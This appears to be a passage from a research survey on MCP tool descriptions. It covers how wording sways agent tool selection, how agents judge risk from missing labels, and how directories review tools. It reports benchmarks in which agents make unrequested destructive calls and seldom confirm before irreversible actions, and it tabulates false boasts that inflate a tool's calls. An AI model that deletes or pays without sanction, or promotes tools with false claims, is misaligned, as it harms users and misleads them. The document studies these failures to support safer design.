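A clear purpose and guidance on when to use the tool helped most, especially when the request contained little information. Accuracy and completeness mattered more for detailed requests. The paper also reports a significant effect for conciseness, but an ordinary chi-squared test on 1,000 requests for each version gives a p-value of about 0.26, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

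In a second experiment, the researchers assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. They improved only one server's description in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

The researchers did not measure how often agents chose the server before its description was improved, so the 20% is not a true baseline. The five original descriptions differed, and agents might already have favored that server or rarely chosen it. Running the same requests with all five original descriptions would have settled this. The paper also doesn't report whether the researchers shuffled the order of the servers, and order can strongly affect which one an agent chooses. Even so, a consistent advantage across ten groups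 is good evidence that descriptions affect selection.

The result is encouraging for honest publishers, because the improved descriptions disclosed side effects and those servers still won. But the experiment changed many things at once, so it can't show whether disclosing side effects helped, hurt or made no difference. It also measured only which server the model chose, and if all five did the job equally well, the user gained nothing from the choice.

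### Boasts that win calls

Publishers can gain the same advantage with descriptions that say nothing useful. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took test cases that each needed one tool and added a second copy of that tool with an edited description. The copies otherwise differed only in a number added to each name. The researchers ran every case in both orders because models are much more likely to pick the first tool in a list. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

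The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited copy as the original.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, to use whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| More detail | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Claim to have over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
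| A usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| All of the above | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The claim to be the most effective tool was false, since the other copy was just as effective, yet adding it increased calls far more than adding detail or a usage example did. OpenAI's o4-mini was susceptible even though it is trained to reason before answering. It correctly used the copy with the claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. The published version of the study, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), extended the comparison from 10 models to 17.

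Boastful edits to the descriptions changed which tool the model called but not how well it did the task. With all the edits combined, GPT-4.1 used at least one copy of the tool correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. A publisher could therefore gain a large share of the calls without making any agent more successful.

Some edits led the model to call both copies. When one description ended with "Developed by Google.", GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 66.7% of cases, the original in 46.5%, and at least one of them in 78.9%. The overlap is

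$$66.7 + 46.5 - 78.9 = 34.3\%$$

so the model made the same correct call to both tools in about a third of cases. With a payment tool, the user would pay twice.

### Wrong text and missing text

When a tool description is missing information, a rewriter that guesses at it can leave the agent worse off than if it had been left out. The best evidence comes from Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. For each model, they collected 600 runs in which the agent had filled in a tool's parameters correctly. They then changed the documentation in six ways, reran the tasks and compared the new parameter values with the correct ones.

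The table shows how often the new values no longer matched what the user wanted, for four of the six changes.

| Model | Order of parameters changed | Required parameters' descriptions removed | Descriptions from unrelated tools | Wrong data types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.7% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 49.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 37.8% |
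| Qwen2.5-Plus | 9.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 14.2% |

Changing the order of the parameters removes no information, so the first column roughly shows how much results vary for unimportant reasons. Removing descriptions produced no more wrong values than reordering did, but wrong descriptions and wrong data types produced more in all four models.

Missing descriptions instead caused agents to leave parameters out. GPT-4o mini did this in 15.3% of cases when descriptions were missing and in 9.3% when they were wrong. The difference matters for safety because a call with a plausible but wrong value can succeed and, for example, cancel the wrong booking. A call without a required parameter usually fails, which gives the agent a chance to notice the error.

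All four models are old, and a description copied from an unrelated tool is a cruder mistake than most rewriters would make. Newer models may notice the mismatch. A plausible falsehood, such as a claim that users can restore a cancelled booking, would be harder to catch because nothing else in the entry would contradict it.

### Rewriting without the code

Whether a rewriter can avoid such falsehoods depends on the information it has. In the selection experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model that wrote the varied descriptions had the server's code. They warn that any rewrite must match what the server does and not overstate its capabilities. The rewriter used by Hasan and colleagues had only the original text, the input schema and the records of a few calls. Those records contain what a tool returned, so they could reveal a limit on dates but not an email that the tool sent without reporting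 it.

That rewriter sometimes added confusion. In the "Limitations" text for the share price tool, it wrote that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which gives an agent nothing to act on. The researchers think vague text like this may be why descriptions with only the purpose and usage guidelines did better in finance.

Automatic rewriting is still attractive because it takes little effort. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) tested it at Microsoft in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, using a workplace assistant that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email or calendar scheduling. Their system writes a first description of each skill from its name alone, then revises it using requests that wrongly reached the skill and requests that should have reached it but didn't.

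The researchers measured F1, which falls when a skill isn't used for requests it should handle or is used for requests it shouldn't. Descriptions tuned by hand scored 79.4%, and those revised once automatically scored 79.2%, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. The automatic process took 3.8 minutes for a skill that had taken a specialist two hours, although the researchers timed manual tuning for only one skill.

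On ToolBench, first-draft descriptions generated from the tool's name alone lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points compared with the original text when the model chose from a short fixed list. They raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points when the system first had to search about 16,000 tools for candidates, perhaps because they contained more words for the search to match. The same description can therefore make a tool easier to find but harder to distinguish from similar tools.

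Feedback on misdirected requests can help a rewriter describe when a skill should be used, but not what the skill changes. Nothing in this process would reveal that a calendar skill emails everyone in a meeting. If the rewriter added an unsupported claim that the skill asks for confirmation first, the F1 score would probably not fall, because the right requests would still reach the skill. The Fudan study's trading tool, whose description included a confirmation prompt that the code lacked, would pass the same test.

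F1 discourages exaggerated descriptions, because a skill described as handling everything would attract the wrong requests and its score would drop. This works because Microsoft runs all nine skills and wants each request to reach the right one. An independent publisher that measures only how often agents choose its own tool faces no such penalty. If a rewriter tried many descriptions and kept the one that won the most calls, it could easily end up with the boasts that Faghih and colleagues tested.

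### Tests that leave out harm

These experiments all measure completed tasks, correct parameters or chosen tools, and none measures whether a better description prevents unwanted side effects. If an agent read the warning about cancellation emails and stopped to ask the user, it might avoid a mistake, but an automatic check for a cancelled booking would record only a failed task.

The extra steps are hard to interpret for the same reason. An agent that takes eight steps instead of five may be checking its facts, which could make it safer, or making more changes, which could make it more dangerous. The published averages combine both kinds of steps.

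No published study appears to have repeated the experiments by Hasan and colleagues or Wang and colleagues with the leading models of late 2026. *DOCSCHISEL* comes closest, with a rewriter that learns from an agent's failed runs. It nearly doubled the success rate compared with the original documentation, a relative gain of 95.89%, and took 12.65 minutes per tool. But it needs practice tasks with known answers, which most publishers don't have. It also keeps whichever description leads to the most completed tasks.

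A direct test would give agents the same tools with and without an accurate warning, and include tasks where the right response is to ask the user or do nothing. Researchers would record every change the agents made, including ones the user didn't want. They could add a third version with a false assurance, such as that the action can be undone, to measure how many more harmful calls it causes.

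## Judging risk when the description is all an agent has

The rewriting experiments measured task completion. But before each call, an agent also has to judge whether the call could do damage, using only the tool entry, the user's request and whatever it can learn from other tools. Which risks the agent can't assess depends on what the entry leaves out.

### Four gaps in one entry

Suppose a user writes, "The Harbor project is almost out of storage. Can you free up some space?" The host has loaded an invented tool with this entry:

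```json
{
  "name": "cleanup",
  "description": "Clean up a project.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "project": { "type": "string" },
      "level": { "type": "integer" },
      "force": { "type": "boolean" },
      "apply": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["project"]
  }
}
```

The `cleanup` tool deletes files from a company's shared drive. At level 1 it removes old versions of documents, and at level 3 it removes everything that nobody has opened for a year. Setting `force` to true includes files that a colleague has locked. If `apply` is false, the tool lists what it would delete, but if `apply` is left out, it deletes the files at once. After deleting files, it emails everyone on the project and cancels the links that outside partners were using to read them. A second server, for programmers, also has a tool called `cleanup`, which removes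 only temporary files that a computer can rebuild.

| Gap | Question it leaves open | What the agent can't tell about `cleanup` |
|---|---|---|
| Vague purpose | What kind of action is this? | Whether it compresses, archives or deletes files |
| Unexplained parameters | How far does it reach, and does it force the action or only preview it? | What level 3 covers, what `force` overrides, and whether leaving out `apply` is safe |
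| Unstated side effects | What else changes? | That partners lose access and colleagues get an email |
| Repeated name | Is this the intended tool? | Whether the call goes to the shared drive or to the temporary files |

Answering one question leaves the others open. If the publisher changed the description to "Deletes old files from a project", it would be clear that the tool deletes something. The agent could still set `force` to true because the user seemed to be in a hurry, or leave out `apply` on the assumption that such a tool starts with a preview.

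A call's arguments can matter as much to its risk as the choice of tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) assigns severity levels to the actions of an office assistant. Ten of the assistant's 24 tools can do something consequential, and for five of those the level depends on the arguments. Creating a calendar event is level 2 or level 4, depending on whether it includes someone from outside. The level for cancelling or rescheduling an event depends on who is already invited, which the arguments don't show, so an agent has to look up the event first, however good the tool's description is.

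The repeated name is partly the host's problem. If it doesn't add a server prefix to tool names, an agent that has used the harmless `cleanup` could easily trust the other `cleanup`.

Undeclared side effects are the hardest gap for an agent to handle because nothing in the text hints at them. A careful agent can notice that "clean up" is vague or that `level` is unexplained and ask about it, but nothing in the entry would prompt it to ask about partners' links. The Fudan study found that an undeclared side effect was the main fault in about 3% of described tools, so some risk remains even when an entry looks complete.

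### Inferring risk from a missing label

`cleanup` also has no `destructiveHint`. How much this should reassure an agent depends on how often destructive tools lack one. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools in the official registry have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step. Using this estimate to calculate the probability that a single tool is destructive requires two more numbers, both of which are assumptions.

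| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools with neither a label nor a confirmation step | 70% (95% interval 43% to 88%) | Estimated by Yao and colleagues |
| Share of all tools that are destructive | 20% | Assumed; the same researchers found 21% in 40 repositories |
| Harmless tools without a destructive label | 97% | Assumed; close to the share of all tools without one in Trofimov and Novikov's census |

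Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{destructive} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.97} \approx 15\%$$

Before looking at the labels, the agent should put the probability at 20%. The missing label lowers it to about 15%, or to between 10% and 18% depending on where the first input falls in its interval. The drop is small because harmless tools usually lack the label too.

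The calculation counts tools as unlabeled only if they also lack a confirmation step. Some tools have a confirmation step but no label, so the share of destructive tools without a label could be as high as 80%, which would make the answer 17%.

The inputs also don't fit together perfectly. They imply that 8.4% of all tools have a destructive label or a confirmation step, but Trofimov and Novikov found a destructive label on only 3.1%. Their figure allows a separate check. Even if every one of those labels were on a tool that really is destructive, the probability for the remaining tools would be

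$$\frac{20 - 3.1}{100 - 3.1} \approx 17\%$$

So few tools have the label that setting them aside hardly changes the mix of those that are left.

An agent can infer much more from a label that is present than from one that is missing. With the same inputs, a tool with a destructive label or a confirmation step has about a 71% chance of being destructive.

The starting probability that a tool is destructive matters more than the missing label. An agent shouldn't start at 20% for a tool called `cleanup`, since many tools with such names probably delete things. If half of them do, the missing label lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%. The publisher's habits also matter. If a company labels 95% of its destructive tools, a missing label on one of its tools lowers the probability from 20% to about 1%. An agent could reasonably rely on that inside the company, but not with a stranger's server.

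### Deciding whether to ask

A 15% chance of damage may be acceptable or reckless, depending on what the damage would be. An agent should ask the user, or check in some other way, when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the call does harm, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $c$ is the cost of asking. The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

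Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer, and recreating deleted files would take four hours. If the probability $p$ of deleting them is 15%, the expected loss is $0.15 \times 240 = 36$ minutes, so the agent should ask. If the worst outcome were five minutes of tidying up, the expected loss would be 45 seconds, and the agent should go ahead.

Under this rule, the missing label rarely changes the decision. At a 20% risk, asking is worthwhile when the loss is more than 5 times the time the question takes. At 15%, the threshold is about 6.5 times. In this example, the missing label therefore matters only for losses between 5 and 6.5 minutes. For anything as serious as a lost contract or a mistaken payment, the agent should ask either way.

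The 15% is the probability that a tool is destructive, which isn't quite the probability of harm. A user who asks for more storage may be happy to lose old drafts, in which case deleting them causes no loss. A poor description can also prevent an agent from sensibly estimating the loss, $L$. If the agent doesn't know whether `cleanup` removes drafts or final contracts, it should allow for the worse case.

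Asking the user helps only if the user can answer. A prompt that shows `cleanup` with the project name "Harbor" gives the user no more information than the agent has. If users would catch only a fraction $r$ of harmful calls, the condition becomes $r \times p \times L > c$, and a poor prompt may not be worth showing. The Model Context Protocol maintainers reported in March that no host showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts. An agent can raise $r$ by asking a more specific question, such as whether it may delete files that nobody has opened for a year, but only if it knows that the tool deletes them.

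Checking often takes less effort than asking. The agent could list the project's files with a read-only tool. It could also get a preview from `cleanup` if the entry explained how, but the published entry doesn't, and trying both values of `apply` to find out could make the very changes the agent wanted to preview.

Trofimov and Novikov describe two checks that a tool can offer. A quote returns a price without buying anything, and a hold reserves something for a limited time. In their example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the airline won't refund the flight. If the agent had requested quotes for both, it would have seen the problem before spending anything. No single tool's description could have prevented this mistake, because neither booking was wrong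 by itself.

A host can also limit the possible damage instead of asking for more confirmations. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where mistakes do little damage. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. An agent with no tools that change anything has to judge risk far less often, but it also can't do tasks such as freeing up storage.

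### Treating every unlabeled tool as destructive

A host could avoid estimating probabilities by following the protocol's defaults and assuming the worst about every unlabeled tool. But this would lead to the increase in needless questions mentioned earlier. Yao and colleagues paired harmless tools that looked suspicious with 25 applications, and the share of pairs in which the application would ask the user rose from 32.5% to 82.6%.

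In about half the pairs, the stricter rule adds a prompt about a harmless tool. The figures can't be converted into prompts per day, because they cover only harmless tools that looked suspicious and count each pair once, however often people use the tool. A user who gets many needless prompts may also start approving prompts without reading them, which would make the useful ones less effective.

Whether the extra prompts are worthwhile depends partly on how one interprets a missing label. One option is to treat it as a warning, as the protocol's defaults do. The best argument for this is that mistaking a harmless tool for a dangerous one wastes a minute, while the opposite mistake can destroy a database. It also stops dishonest publishers from making a dangerous tool look safer by leaving the label out. Honest publishers of harmless tools can avoid the extra prompts by adding a read-only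 label.

There is some statistical support for this reading when a tool has no annotations of any kind. The 15% figure doesn't apply to that case, because the 97% of harmless tools without a destructive label include many with an explicit read-only label. Suppose that 70% of destructive tools have no annotations at all, as a rough figure, and let $N$ be the share of all tools with none. The probability that a completely unlabeled tool is destructive is then

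$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{N}$$

If $N$ is 47%, the share in the remote census without its largest publisher, the result is 30%, and silence is a warning. If $N$ is 82%, the share on popular servers, the result is 17%, and silence is mildly reassuring. At 70%, silence is neither. These figures combine surveys of different servers, so they show only that how to interpret silence depends on the catalog.

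The other reading is that a missing label is uninformative. Most servers label either all their tools or none, so a missing label reflects the developer's habits more than the tool. If a host treats every missing label as a warning, it will show the same prompt for `cleanup` as for a harmless file search, and the user will have no reason to look harder at one than at the other.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what to do and the second about what to believe. An agent can keep its estimate near the starting probability and still ask whenever the possible loss is large. Neither reading supports treating a description's silence about risk as a sign of safety. Trofimov and Novikov make the related argument that software should distinguish which of a tool's promised properties are established, assumed or unknown, because acting on an assumption,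 such as trying to undo an action that can't really be undone, is itself a kind of failure.

### Sorting public tools by risk from their text

Researchers who classify public tools from their descriptions also have to decide what missing information means, but for thousands of tools at once. In the largest such study covered here, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from GitHub and the marketplace Smithery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted each tool into one of three groups based on its name, description and input schema, along with a summary of the server.

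| Group | What the tools do | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read or gather information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Plan, calculate or analyze | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Human reviewers agreed with the model's choice for 81% of the tools they checked, which is reasonable evidence that the descriptions support the classifications. Their agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate, since reviewers could all classify a tool as a lookup if its description didn't mention that it also records every query. The dataset also leaves out servers whose documentation didn't clearly define their tools, and those are the hardest to judge for risk.

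Action tools include both those that add a calendar entry and those that place a trade, so the category is only a rough sign of danger. Stein therefore also estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. In an O\*NET survey, workers rated how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration.

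Scoring a tool by the job it matches is useful for showing where agents are gaining influence, which was Stein's aim, but it doesn't rate the tool itself. A tool that restarts a test server and one that wipes a live database could both match the same administrator's job and get the same score, even though an agent needs to know the difference before deciding whether to call either one.

Stein's instructions to the model also include a sample answer for a server with almost no documentation. The answer reads "no data - assuming not for payments" and gives the server the lowest possible score for handling payments. On another question, the same answer chooses the riskier of two options, rating the server as giving access to an open-ended environment. Stein's count of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. If the model followed this example, the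 count would miss any server that didn't document the ability.

A smaller classification shows why a tool's function is a poor guide to its risk. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* used GPT-4o to sort tools by function from their descriptions alone, and the researchers then reviewed the categories. The largest category, "platform operation", held 44.4% of the tools, while file access held 6.1% and running commands 5.0%. Operating a platform could mean listing projects or deleting them, so for nearly half the tools, the category doesn't answer the first of the four questions about `cleanup`.

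Even complete information wouldn't make everyone agree on which tools are dangerous. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, ran all 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and found that 49 of them change something. Two people and two language models then judged which functions were destructive, three of the four working from the source code. All four agreed on 38 of the 49. The people and the models disagreed about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, whether removing an empty folder is destructive, and whether filing a support ticket affects other people.

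The four annotators each marked between 16 and 21 of the 128 functions as destructive, and 24 functions were marked by at least one annotator. These counts range from 12.5% to 19% of the total. If the starting probability were 12.5% instead of the 20% assumed earlier, a missing label would lower it to about 9%. A definition broad enough to include all of Stein's action tools would raise the starting probability to 36%, and a missing label would lower that to 29%. In both cases, the choice of definition changes the estimate more than the missing label does.

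### Experiments on warnings and caution

No published experiment appears to have removed information about risk from tool entries and measured whether agents became less careful. *CAREFUL-Bench*, from November 2026, comes closest, but it added such information instead. None of the 128 original function descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays, although names such as `delete_message` often make it obvious. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels to the descriptions in the style of MCP's annotations, then ran the same 800 conversations with and without the labels on Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

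The labels made no measurable difference. Average task success changed by at most 1.9 percentage points for any model, and no change was statistically significant. Three models made slightly fewer unrequested destructive calls, and the other five made more. Haiku's count fell from 201 to 193, while Falcon3-7B's rose from 366 to 464. Some models asked a question instead of acting in slightly more turns, with the count rising from 143 to 160 for Haiku and from 260 to 276 for Qwen3-8B.

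This is fairly good evidence that adding true-or-false labels to the text isn't enough to make these models careful. It is weaker evidence about descriptions in general, for several reasons:

- The models received no instruction to use the labels.
- A label such as `destructiveHint: true` gives less detail than a sentence like "Emails a cancellation notice to every attendee."
- The user had often requested the destructive action, so a warning gave the model little new reason to stop.
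- The labels came from an earlier round of annotation that marked only 17 functions as destructive, so seven of the final 24 carried the wrong value.

A further test suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who could answer the models' questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six while confirming every such call first. Having its questions answered raised Haiku's average task success by 4.4 percentage points, but most of the questions were about details of the task. The models seldom asked for permission, even when a function's name made its effect clear.

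Training a model to use the labels helped only a little. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an office assistant's tools and tested it on 547 online-shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. In every version, the instructions told the model to confirm before any irreversible action. One version was also trained with descriptions that stated each tool's effect, and with different tool names in a third of its office examples so that the model couldn't just memorize which names needed confirmation.

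| Model | Destructive calls without confirmation | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7 | 74.4% |
| Fine-tuned without effect labels | 24 | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned with effect labels and varied names | 19 | 83.9% |

The fall from 24 to 19 wasn't statistically significant. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, which is more encouraging, but the experiment changed both the labels and the names, so either could have caused the improvement. The model was most careful before any fine-tuning. Its caution then couldn't have come from effect labels, which it didn't have yet, and probably came from a general habit of asking before spending money. Training it to finish tasks efficiently weakened that habit, and the labels didn't fully restore it.

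Other experiments test how agents judge risk without changing how much they know about the tool. *SafeToolBench* (2025) scores the risk of a request from three angles: the user's instruction, the tool itself, and the two together. Leaving out the tool angle lowered GPT-4o's performance by at least 10%. Thinking about the tool therefore helps a model recognize risky requests, but the experiment did not test the effect of removing text from the tool's documentation.

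An entry's format can matter as well as its content. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they receive tool specifications as structured schemas. It proposes having the model judge safety from a plain-text version of the specification, then make the call with the original schema. This substantially improved safety for four models on two benchmarks. The tests concerned harmful requests, so it isn't clear that plain text would also help a model notice an unexplained `force` parameter when the request is harmless.

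*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) separately tests whether an agent knows in the abstract that an action is risky, whether it recognizes the risk partway through a task, and whether it then acts safely. As the title indicates, agents can pass the first test and fail the last. An experiment on missing tool descriptions would need the same separation, because an agent that ignores a warning can make exactly the same call as an agent that never received one.

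## Requirements at publication and checks afterwards

A tool's author is in the best position to warn agents about its side effects, because the author knows the code. A registry or app directory can refuse to list a poor entry, and a host application can detect when an entry differs from the one its user approved. All of them need to check the entry again after an update. OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed rules for tools in their own directories, while the official registry has almost none.

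### Advice for authors

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, explaining what the writer might take for granted, such as special query formats, the meaning of specialist terms and how records relate to each other. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

Anthropic then suggests giving an agent realistic tasks that need several calls and reading the transcripts. Frequent errors from invalid parameters may mean the explanations are unclear. Anthropic used this method to discover that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and fixed the problem by rewording the tool's description. Someone reading the original description would probably not have predicted that mistake.

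Anthropic's advice on dividing up tools is inconsistent. It recommends that developers building their own applications combine related actions, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an `action` parameter, so that the model has fewer tools to choose from. But for its public directory, it rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, and prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. The directory's rule is better for safety, because a combined tool has only one set of labels. If one of its actions deletes data, the author has to label the whole tool destructive, and the host may ask for confirmation even when the agent is only reading data.

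### The official registry

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep low-quality servers and servers with security vulnerabilities. The closest their policy comes to a rule about accuracy is its definition of spam, which includes servers whose descriptions are full of marketing copy and unrelated to their code.

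The registry's automatic checks cover identity and format. According to MCP Registry, publishers must prove they control an account or domain, and those who list an npm package must also put the server's registry name inside the package. This stops people from listing packages they don't control. The registry also limits the length of free-text fields. It can't check tool descriptions because its records don't contain any.

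Model Context Protocol advises host applications to use marketplaces, which can add their own checks, instead of the registry. This protects users only if the marketplace checks its tools.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to plugins, the packages listed in ChatGPT's directory, many of which include an MCP server. The guidelines address most of the faults that surveys have measured. Each description must be accurate about what the tool is for, what it does and when a model should call it, and must disclose side effects and important limits. OpenAI also bans names such as `best` and `official`, and descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over another. These bans cover the kind of boast that got tools the most calls in the experiments by Faghih and colleagues.

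| | Official registry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | No requirement | Purpose, behavior, when to use, limitations, side effects | What the tool does and when to call it |
| Labels | No requirement | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each true or false | A title, and read-only or destructive as applicable |
| Checks before listing | Ownership and format | Tool scan, then automated or manual review | Automatic scan, plus tests by reviewers for some servers |
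| Changed tool entry | Not recorded | Old entry stays until the new one passes | No resubmission needed |

OpenAI defines "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does, and requires `destructiveHint` to be true for any message that the sender can't take back. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* adds that the label must be true even if only one mode or a default setting causes the damage. An author who publishes the same server in several places should follow the stricter definition, since an overcautious label is usually the safer mistake.

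Checking that labels exist is much easier than checking that labels and descriptions are true. OpenAI's submission form blocks any server that doesn't set all three hints, as one developer found in *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), and Anthropic's submission portal flags tools without titles or labels. To check accuracy, OpenAI asks for test prompts with expected answers and, if the server needs a login, a demo account. Its automated review can flag a label that doesn't seem to match the tool's behavior, and the developer can appeal. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often this review is right.

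Anthropic automatically scans each server and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. If a server seems especially useful, Anthropic may have reviewers test each of its tools and then label it "Verified". Anthropic warns users that this label is not a security audit. The tests can also miss side effects. A reviewer who tried the invented `cancel_room_booking` tool would learn about the emails only by checking an attendee's inbox.

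Both companies also ban some dangerous tools, including those that transfer money. OpenAI bans tools that make investment trades too, so the trading tool in the Fudan study would not qualify for its directory.

### Changes after approval

OpenAI periodically fetches each listed server's tool entries and compares them with the approved ones. If the author has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it as soon as a scan detects the change. New tools become available after they pass automated checks. If an entry has changed, users keep the old version until the new one passes.

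Delaying changed entries until they are approved protects users from malicious rewrites, but it can also leave an honest entry out of date. Suppose a developer adds a late-cancellation fee to `cancel_room_booking` and updates the description to mention it. The new code takes effect immediately, because OpenAI stores only the entry and every call goes to the developer's live server. Until the new description is approved, the model sees the old one, which doesn't mention the fee. The developer can prevent this by waiting for approval before introducing the fee.

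Anthropic says developers can change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". The December version omits that statement but doesn't describe any re-review of changed tools.

A host application can protect its users regardless of what the directory does. When a user approves a server, the host can store a *hash* of each tool entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. It can then compare hashes at every connection and show the user what changed before the model receives the new text.

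### Proposals for new labels

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have set up a group to coordinate proposals for new annotations. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four draft proposals: the trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI, a broader set of annotations, a way to state model preferences, and a feature called Tool Resolution.

Tool Resolution would let a host send the server the arguments of a planned call and ask how the tool would behave with them. For the invented `cleanup` tool, the server could reply that a call with `apply` set to false only lists files, while setting it to true deletes them. The host could then allow the preview and ask the user about the deletion, though it would still have to trust the server's answer.

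The group can only make recommendations. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggested asking what a host would do differently because of each proposed label, and whether the label would be useful coming from an untrusted server. They argue that if a label helps only when it is true, access controls or other enforcement should do the job instead. The most common problem with the four existing hints is that developers leave them out, and they could leave out new optional ones too.

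### Automated quality scores

Automated scoring can cover far more tools than human reviewers can. Glama's system first extracts basic facts from each tool entry, such as the number of parameters, and calculates a hash. A language model then grades the entry and must justify each score in two or three sentences. In Shree's results, 54.1% of tools earned an A, 19.4% a B, 23.8% a C and 2.7% a D. The written justifications may be more useful to an author than the grade, since they can point to a specific missing sentence.

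Arcade's *Building Better MCP Tools* gives results from more than 2,000 servers but counts faults instead of grading tools on a scale.

| Fault | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Missing descriptions | 6,568 |
| No guidance on handling errors | 1,899 |
| No output schema | 1,407 |
| No guidance on long lists of results | 694 |
| Missing limits on parameter values | 691 |
| Destructive tools without a confirmation step | 417 |
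| Inconsistent names | 401 |
| Missing annotations | 137 |

These counts are hard to use because Arcade doesn't report how many tools it examined or define a missing description. If servers average about nine tools, as in the Fudan study, 6,568 missing descriptions would mean that more than a third of all tools lack one, while other surveys found between 0% and 11.3%. Arcade may also be counting missing explanations of parameters or return values. The figure for annotations seems far too low, since Afsar found 1,626 unlabeled tools on just 122 servers. Arcade's list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how common each fault is.

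Both scores come from companies with an interest in the results. Glama runs the directory it grades, and Arcade links each fault to its own design advice.

A score based on text also can't confirm that the text is true. If a developer added a false statement to the description of `cancel_room_booking` that users can restore a booking for 30 days, Glama's grader might raise the score because the description covers the tool's behavior more fully. Checking the description against the tool's label could expose some false statements, but not if the label is wrong in the same way.

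### How often published text changes

Bharti measured how quickly text in the official registry goes out of date, using 120 copies of the registry taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026 and covering 19,099 servers. The descriptions in this study are the registry's summaries of whole servers, limited to 100 characters each, not the tool descriptions that a model receives.

Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% had registry records in which no field changed during the observation period, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Server descriptions changed even less often, with 3.3% of servers having a changed description within 30 days and 6.9% within 89 days.

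Because the same servers change repeatedly, a daily rate of change is a poor guide to how many servers have changed. On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed in some way. If each change were equally likely to affect any server, the share of records changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

but the measured share was 11.9%.

Kraishan reports a much higher rate of change for a narrower group. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address at some point. More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different hostname while keeping the same registry name. Many may have just switched hosting companies, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users that their data now goes somewhere else.

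Tool entries seem to change more often than registry summaries. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, 32.5% of the tools in servers' initial versions had been modified by the latest version, and another 22.1% had been deprecated. The servers and time spans differ from Bharti's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a registry that monitors only its own summaries would probably miss most changes to tools.

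### Deciding when to check again

An unchanged description can mean that the tool hasn't changed or that nobody has updated the text, so the decision to check again should also depend on the code.

| | Code unchanged | Code changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry unchanged** | Wait for the next routine check | Compare the old entry with the new code |
| **Entry changed** | Find out whether the edit fixed an error or introduced one | Review the tool as if it were new |

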